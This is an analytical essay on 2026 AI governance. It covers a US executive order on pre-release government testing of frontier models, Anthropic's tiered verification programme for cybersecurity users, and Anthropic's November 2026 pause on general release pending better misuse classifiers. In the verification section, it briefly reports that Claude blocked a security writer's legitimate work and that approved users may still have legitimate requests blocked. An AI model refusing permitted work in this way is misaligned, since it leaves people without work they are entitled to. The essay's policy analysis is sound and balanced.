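The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, had already set out a role for the government before models are released. Under the planned framework, a developer can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

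The order describes all this as voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. The tests concern cybersecurity, so the order is narrower than a full dual-use analysis and would not necessarily cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The voluntary part soon looked doubtful. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

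*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary system of prior approval. That description seems fair. No law required OpenAI to seek approval, but it changed its launch at the government's request and waited for permission to widen it.

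Supporters of government testing can point out that officials may know about threats that a company can't see. Anthropic itself promised evaluators early access to its models and safeguards, along with help from its staff. The more serious complaint is secrecy. Conner (2026), who also wrote the centre's analysis, says in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but still had not published it in October. Companies and users therefore cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

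The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it fears favouritism, partly because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. In a hypothetical example, officials give one political party's committee early access to a strong model before an election and refuse the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an unpublished list of trusted partners would make it hard to detect.

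### Who gets approval

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of approval for security work with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
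| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos. Individuals must show an official photo ID and may have to take a live picture of themselves. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for the second tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. The higher tiers also require background checks and secure devices, which make it harder for a thief to use an approved account.

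Large-scale data destruction, extortion and election interference remain forbidden to everyone, including approved users, who may still have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion.

The programme lets Anthropic consider who is asking, an important part of dual-use analysis that the classifiers can't handle. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that a government could force it to hand over its access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. Anthropic therefore treats some state customers as a possible route to misuse, which an analysis limited to criminals would miss. But it also reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government, which therefore helps decide which organisations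 in other countries may use that tier.

Large, established organisations gain most from this arrangement. They got access first, in April, and they already have the certificates, secure devices and staff that applications require. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. A new company with two skilled testers and no track record has to compete with firms that already have Mythos. It also can't sell a security product that lets customers give the model their own instructions, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products.

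Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the first tier. Under the earlier system, AppSec Santa's writer got approval on the same spring day that Claude blocked the writer's work. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The White House order also asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. These measures could narrow the gap between defenders with little money and those with more, but a small hospital also needs someone who can fix the flaws the model finds.

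Giving everyone the same access would not treat everyone equally either, since it would also help people who attack hospitals that cannot defend themselves. The stronger objection is that Anthropic sells the model, writes the rules and judges the applications, and a refused applicant can only apply again. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals, but Anthropic and the US government still make the main decisions.

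### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause affects who can use models Anthropic has already built. It is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports.

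A classifier that misses, say, one harmful request in a thousand is less adequate for a stronger model, because each miss does more damage when the model can carry out a more serious attack. Anthropic could compensate with a larger safety margin, but that would block honest users more often, and they had already complained about Fable. Only better classifiers would reduce both problems at once, so a pause to develop them is reasonable.

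Anthropic gave up sales and some of its lead over competitors, which makes its decision more credible than a statement of concern alone. But Amodei did not specify what error rate would end the pause, so outsiders cannot judge whether the classifiers have met the standard or whether commercial pressure has lowered it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread because recruits and customers reward them. If competitors don't follow, people who want a stronger model can buy one elsewhere, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

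The pause covers only general release. Anthropic could still give a new model to approved organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview, while everyone else waits until the classifiers are ready.
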